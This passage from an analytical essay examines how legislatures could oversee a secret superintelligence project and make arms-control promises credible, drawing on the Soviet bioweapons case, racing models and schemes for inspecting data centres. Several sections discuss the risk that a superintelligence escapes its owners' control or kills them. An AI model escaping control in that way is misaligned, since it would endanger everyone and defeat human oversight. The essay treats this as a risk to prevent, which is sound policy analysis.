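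Soviet leaders made the opposite choice at about the same time. They approved a large new programme to genetically engineer bacteria and viruses that would be better suited to war than natural strains. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons but set up no system of inspections.

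American restraint probably did not cause the Soviet expansion. Zilinskas considers several influences on the decision, including how Soviet leaders saw foreign threats and how the military acquired weapons. Soviet biology had also fallen behind, and some biologists used the promise of new weapons to get support for genetic engineering. These pressures might have led to the same Soviet programme even if Nixon had kept the American one.

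Besides five military sites, the programme included nearly 50 institutes and factories working under civilian cover, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Many belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. In *Biohazard*, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, Alibek, lists the ministries of defence, agriculture and health among the participants, along with the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the KGB. His list does not include the country's legislature, the Supreme Soviet, which normally approved whatever party leaders put before it.

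An outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 made American officials suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed it on bad meat. The programme's full scale emerged only when insiders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989, more than 17 years after the treaty was signed, and Alibek followed in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and he ordered the work to stop. *Nuclear blindness* recounts that the United States and Britain were still challenging Russia about the programme in 1993. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that it was offensive.

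Neither country's legislature discovered the Soviet programme. By the standards of earlier cases, Congress had done well. It demanded figures, restricted the American work and saw it end, but Soviet conduct did not improve. Unlike the ban on anti-satellite tests, Nixon's decision was unconditional, and American officials could not see inside a Soviet vaccine factory as they could track a Soviet satellite.

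The United States came to little harm from its restraint, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Legislators could not count on that deterrence against a rival with superintelligence. If the first state to build it could disarm all the others, a rival that cheated for 17 years would have had far longer than it needed.

### What China's legislature can do

China is the rival that American officials usually have in mind. Its legislature, the National People's Congress, has nearly 3,000 deputies and meets in full for about a week each March. A Standing Committee of about 170 members does most of the legislature's work between these meetings.

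China's National People's Congress and its Standing Committee have more formal power than the US Congress, but the Communist Party's leaders make the decisions first. The constitution lets the full congress approve the budget, choose and remove the chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces, and appoint committees to investigate particular questions. Yet it has never rejected a bill or budget that the party's leaders put before it. The Standing Committee has sometimes been more independent, and in 1999 it defeated a bill on fuel taxes by a single vote, but it has shown no such independence over weapons.

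If China had its own Quarry, no known rule would require anyone to tell the deputies in its legislature. They vote on a defence budget whose published version gives little more than a total, about 1.8 trillion yuan in 2025. Party and military investigators, who do not answer to the legislature, do most of the checking. They have uncovered serious corruption in weapons buying, and in 2024 the party expelled two former defence ministers. These investigators might well catch a Chinese David Rush, but they would not question a project that the top leaders wanted.

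The Standing Committee's most useful power is ratifying treaties. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996, and it could pass laws to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. But the government can also use the committee to delay an agreement. China signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, and its officials have said for more than twenty years that the legislature is considering it.

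A Chinese law that limited AI would therefore give Washington some evidence of what the party's leaders intended that year, but it would do little to bind them, since they could change or ignore it. American officials should also be careful about assuming the worst. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warns that American haste could provoke it to start.

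### Making a promise believable

A state that wants to reassure a rival has to make a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to believe it will keep. This is difficult because a government planning to break its promise can make the same speeches as one planning to keep it.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this problem to AI. They imagine that the United States is about to build AI so powerful that it could threaten other nuclear states' survival. A frightened rival might attack first. To prevent that, American leaders would have to show that they would not use the technology to destroy or subjugate other countries. (This is a promise about how to use powerful AI, and a government could make it while building the AI as fast as possible.)

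One way to be believed is to send a costly signal, an action that a government with bad intentions would be less willing to take. The kind of cost matters. To use invented numbers, suppose that a few years without a rival's attack are worth 50 to a peaceful American government and 150 to an aggressive one, which would use the time to prepare to dominate the rival.

Both governments would pay 40 now to look peaceful, so the rival would learn nothing from it, and only the aggressive government would pay 60. Money spent in advance, which theorists call a sunk cost, is therefore a poor signal. A government sends a better signal by tying its hands, as political scientists call it, with a penalty of 120 that it pays only if it breaks its promise. The peaceful government expects never to pay it, and the aggressive one would lose more than the 100 it hoped to gain from domination.

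Patell and Guest identify two problems that make it hard for a country to bind itself to a promise. The first is that AI could shift the balance of power. If it raised the gain from domination from 100 to 1,000, for example, a penalty of 120 would no longer be enough to deter a country from seeking it. Most penalties would also weaken as the United States grew stronger, because other countries could do less to punish it. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an enemy.

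The other problem is that intentions can change. A rival may trust this president but not the next, or may suspect that overwhelming power would change anyone who held it. If each new president had a one in ten chance of being aggressive, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one of the next three would be aggressive.

A legislature might help with the problem that intentions change, because a law usually outlasts the president who signs it. Patell and Guest therefore suggest several changes to American institutions. The Pentagon could stop using waivers for special access programmes that produce weapons derived from AI. It could also declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression, and include its under secretary for policy, who helps oversee these programmes, in talks with rivals.

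The ban on waivers would be most convincing as a statute, since a new secretary of defence could quickly reverse a department policy. But even with a statute, a rival that read about special rules for AI weapons might conclude that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

Patell and Guest would also strengthen Congress's say over the use of force. Presidents have ordered air strikes on Libya, Syria and Iran without asking Congress first, and several bills to require consultation have failed. One of them defined a significant conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so a new law would need a definition that covers such attacks.

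For covert action, Congress could replace the requirement to report "in a timely fashion" with a deadline of a fixed number of days, and abolish the power to keep renewing the restriction of reports to the Gang of Eight. It could also require notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action amounts to the use of force.

Patell and Guest admit that none of these measures would be enough alone. They also discuss much stronger ones, such as keeping many American AI chips in a foreign country that could destroy them if the United States broke its word, but they think the government is very unlikely to agree. More hopefully, they argue that a rival need not be certain of American goodwill. It may already doubt that AI could give anyone total dominance, or that the United States would use it that way, so modest reassurance might be enough to make war look like the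 worse choice.

### Reassurance from behind closed doors

Strict limits on Quarry in the classified annex would not reassure officials in Beijing, who could not read them. If Chinese spies obtained the annex, they would learn about Quarry and its limits at the same time, and might suspect that American officials had planted the document.

A lack of public complaint from Congress would not reassure China either. Chinese officials can read the American law on waived programmes, so they know that Congress as a whole might never hear of a project like Quarry.

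Secret oversight may still reduce the danger to the rival. A committee could stop reckless tests or an illegal attack without anyone abroad hearing about it. But the rival will not change its plans because of safety improvements it cannot see.

Congress can make the rules public even when the details of a programme stay secret. A rival could read a law that banned waivers for AI or required an outside board to approve large training runs. It could also watch the opposition party, which has good reasons to expose a president who breaks a public law. If the party's members were in a position to know about a breach, their silence would be some evidence that the president was complying. Wide access to secret programmes within Congress therefore offers a rival some reassurance, although the rival would remember Stellar Wind, a surveillance programme that a president began in spite of a public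 law and hid from most of Congress for four years.

### A race in numbers

More openness is not always safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) showed this with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In the model, each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows the work, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. It would lose to a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.7, and the world would face a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

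A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's safe victory depends on how hostile the teams are. In the most hostile case it is also worth 0, so each team considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

The table works through the model's formulas for two fully hostile teams with a maximum capability of 2.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level, on average | Chance of disaster |
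|---|---|---|
| Neither its own capability nor its rival's | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 0.67 | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 0.58 | 42% |

A team that doesn't know its position in the race gains little by cutting safety, since it may be far ahead or far behind. When both teams can see that they are close, a small cut can decide the race, so each has a reason to be less safe than the other. A leader with a known advantage of only 0.2 can't raise its safety level above 0.2 without risking its lead, and at that level the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With an advantage of 1 or more, it can be completely safe and still win.

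Different numbers can reverse the order of the last two rows, but the risk is never higher when teams know nothing than when they know something. Other changes matter as much. Adding a third team to the first row raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33 per cent. If each team in the last row thought a rival's safe victory was half as good as its own, the chance of disaster would fall from 42 to 23 per cent.

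This model describes a race that nobody is trying to stop, because its teams choose once and cannot make agreements. It is still useful to legislators as a warning that a public hearing at which officials said Quarry was three months ahead of China could make both projects more reckless. Evidence that a project is obeying a limit, by contrast, can give the other side a reason to obey as well. A sensible inspection system would report whether each side was within the limit and reveal as little as possible about how close either was to finishing.

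### Does the side with a law lose?

Legislators who propose limits on AI often hear that if a law binds only one side, the other will win. Whether this is true depends on how far ahead the restrained side is and how strict the law is.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up rather than six, because at the start about 81 per cent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that supply shrinks as the gap closes. A leader that slowed down could keep its lead while using as little as 0.9 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. If the leader used only 0.5 per cent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

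These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of the United States or China. They suggest that a country with a real lead could pause briefly or slow down for a long time without losing its lead, but could not halt for long. A slowdown also uses up some of the lead, which leaves less time to react later.

In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race at full speed. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone cuts it to 29 per cent, and a joint pause of the same length cuts it to 27 per cent. A one-year pause by the leader alone is therefore almost as safe for the world as a joint one, but the leader gives up its whole advantage. A joint pause can last longer, and after two years the chance of catastrophe falls to 7 per cent.

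Much of this depends on the assumption that whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other project. Without that assumption, even a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79 per cent, because the follower eventually completes its own, less careful work. Some domestic safety rules can also backfire while a rival is racing. In Gan's model, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader's project safer but raises the danger to the world, because it slows the leader late in the race and lets the follower catch up when AI is most powerful.

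Congress could reduce the disadvantage of a one-sided law by limiting the pause to a few months, or by ending it if the rival visibly passed a stated threshold, as it did with anti-satellite tests.

### The case for racing and "The Manhattan Trap"

People who want the United States to race make a serious argument. The first state with superintelligence might gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps including the ability to disable its enemies' nuclear weapons. China may build superintelligence whatever Americans do, and its government could cheat on any agreement, as the Soviet Union did. It would then be safer for a democracy to win, preferably with enough of a lead to spend time on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024. So did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wanted democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" but has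 since called for a slower pace.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing a mistake. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia would have strong reason to attack an American project before it finished. A system able to defeat any army could also kill its owners if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have as much power over other Americans as over foreigners, so Congress probably could not supervise them.

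Leaders who recognise these dangers may still build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10 per cent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they hold back, an outcome they consider as bad as losing control. These leaders will choose to build it, even though they know it might kill everyone. They might change their minds if they were confident that China would hold back too.

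Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a "trust dilemma" and illustrate it with points. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state does better on average by holding back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. At even odds, holding back is worth 5 points on average, while racing is worth 1.5.

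The result depends on valuing a solo win at 2, and race advocates think it would be worth much more. If it were worth 12, each state would do better by racing whatever it expected the other to do, and trust alone could never stop them. That game is the prisoner's dilemma, the version Gan uses. The two sides of the debate therefore disagree mainly about how good it would be to win. People who expect the winner to lose control of its AI, or to start a war on the way, will value winning less than people who expect a clean victory.

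Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, puts the value very low. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because nobody knows how to control the system it would produce, and he wants the United States to build AI tools for particular jobs instead. Barnett and Scher also think an American national project would carry high risks of war and loss of control. They would prefer governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, even if those governments have not yet agreed to use it.

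*The Manhattan Trap* is weaker on how easily states could reach an agreement. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI, which would make it easier to ban the project without banning civilian AI too. But companies now train their strongest models for ordinary customers, and the same model may write software for a bank and help design its own successor. Katzke and Futerman also assume that leaders are rational and well informed. A leader who underestimated the danger would see a prisoner's dilemma instead of the question of trust the paper describes, and could wreck an agreement that suited everyone else.

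The assumption of total dominance may also be wrong. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear states could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If so, losing the race would be less terrible than advocates of racing fear, and Congress could risk more to slow an American project.

### Inspecting each other's data centres

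Patell and Guest point out that a treaty needs evidence both that each state's declared AI systems are within the rules and that the state has no undeclared ones. The second is much harder to show, because inspecting a known data centre cannot rule out a hidden one elsewhere.

Researchers have suggested many ways to check a rival's AI work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals, one of which lists up to a hundred measures. Some rely on satellites, which can detect data centres and the heat they give off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looks at controls on the chips themselves. The United States and China could use these controls to check each other's promises about the size of training runs, or many countries could set up an inspectorate like those for nuclear and chemical weapons.

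Gan describes a fuller scheme, Plan A, from the research group AI Futures Project. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and in 2035 they would pause for five years, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts. During the pause:

- each country would declare its computing power;
- inspectors would count chips and audit data centres;
- training would take place only in audited data centres;
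- researchers would work openly.

A state can reasonably worry about what inspectors might learn. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms control is rare largely because inspections thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping to an agreement may also expose its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that train very advanced AI away from those that the armed forces use every day, so that inspectors could visit the training site without seeing the military one.

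Military AI is a harder case. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for several countries to check each other's compliance, because present commitments mostly leave each party to check itself. It proposes tamper-resistant safeguards and a system for monitoring the computing power used to develop military AI. Arms control agreements could be built on this system if research confirms that limiting computing power reduces the risk, but counting chips would become less useful as training methods improved.

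Inspections can deter cheating without catching every case. Gan gives mutual restraint a value of 2.5 to each country, a race 1.0, and a successful secret breakout 3.2. If cheating is detected in time, the countries end up back in a race, so a country that cheats risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 per cent. At that rate, though, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A government that feared for its survival would probably want a much higher chance of detection.

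Inspectors also have less time to catch a cheat as a pause goes on, because countries keep buying chips and a country that starts cheating later catches up faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need twelve months to catch the paused leader at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two years. Inspectors would have to work faster and faster, and after about 19 months the cost of monitoring would exceed what the countries gain from the agreement. Halving that cost would extend this to nearly 32 months, still well short of Plan A's five years. A follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause. Limiting new chips would presumably keep the time from shrinking as quickly.

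### What a legislature could add to a treaty

Presidents and diplomats can negotiate a demanding agreement, but they cannot put it into effect alone. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If every senator voted, Democrats in the new Senate would need at least 11 Republicans to join them in approving a treaty. A president can instead ask both chambers of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as Nixon did in 1972 with a temporary limit on nuclear missiles.

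Approval by Congress makes a promise more believable because it shows that the president's opponents accept it too. But Congress may refuse, as the Senate did with the test-ban treaty in 1999, and leave other countries less willing to negotiate next time. Legislators who had followed the talks and seen the intelligence would be less likely to be surprised.

Inspectors would also need a legal right to enter private property, since companies own most of the large data centres. Congress faced this problem with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit chemical plants. It passed the necessary law in 1998, more than a year after the treaty took effect. The law let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for testing. If Congress did the same for AI, Chinese legislators could easily copy the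 exceptions.

A legislature can reduce a rival's weapons capacity by funding its dismantling. In 1991, on a proposal from Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on helping the collapsing Soviet Union secure and destroy its weapons. The programme later paid to dismantle a huge anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. This is the clearest case of a legislature reducing a rival's biological weapons capacity, but it happened only after the rival state had collapsed and its successors had agreed to help.

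The strongest argument for prioritising mutual verification is that it deals with the rival directly, which no domestic law can do. But it could take years to negotiate, and Congress would still need to supervise American projects both before and after an agreement. If the United States signed a treaty while Quarry was running as a waived programme, most senators would not know that the declaration of American computing power they were voting on was false.

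Congress could guard against this by requiring an independent inspector general with access to every special access programme to check the American declaration before the vote. It could also protect anyone who reported a hidden project to the treaty's inspectors. Insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and insiders might be the first to expose a secret data centre. An American engineer would have a better chance of reporting one safely than a Chinese engineer, so China's government would have to accept other forms of inspection to compensate.
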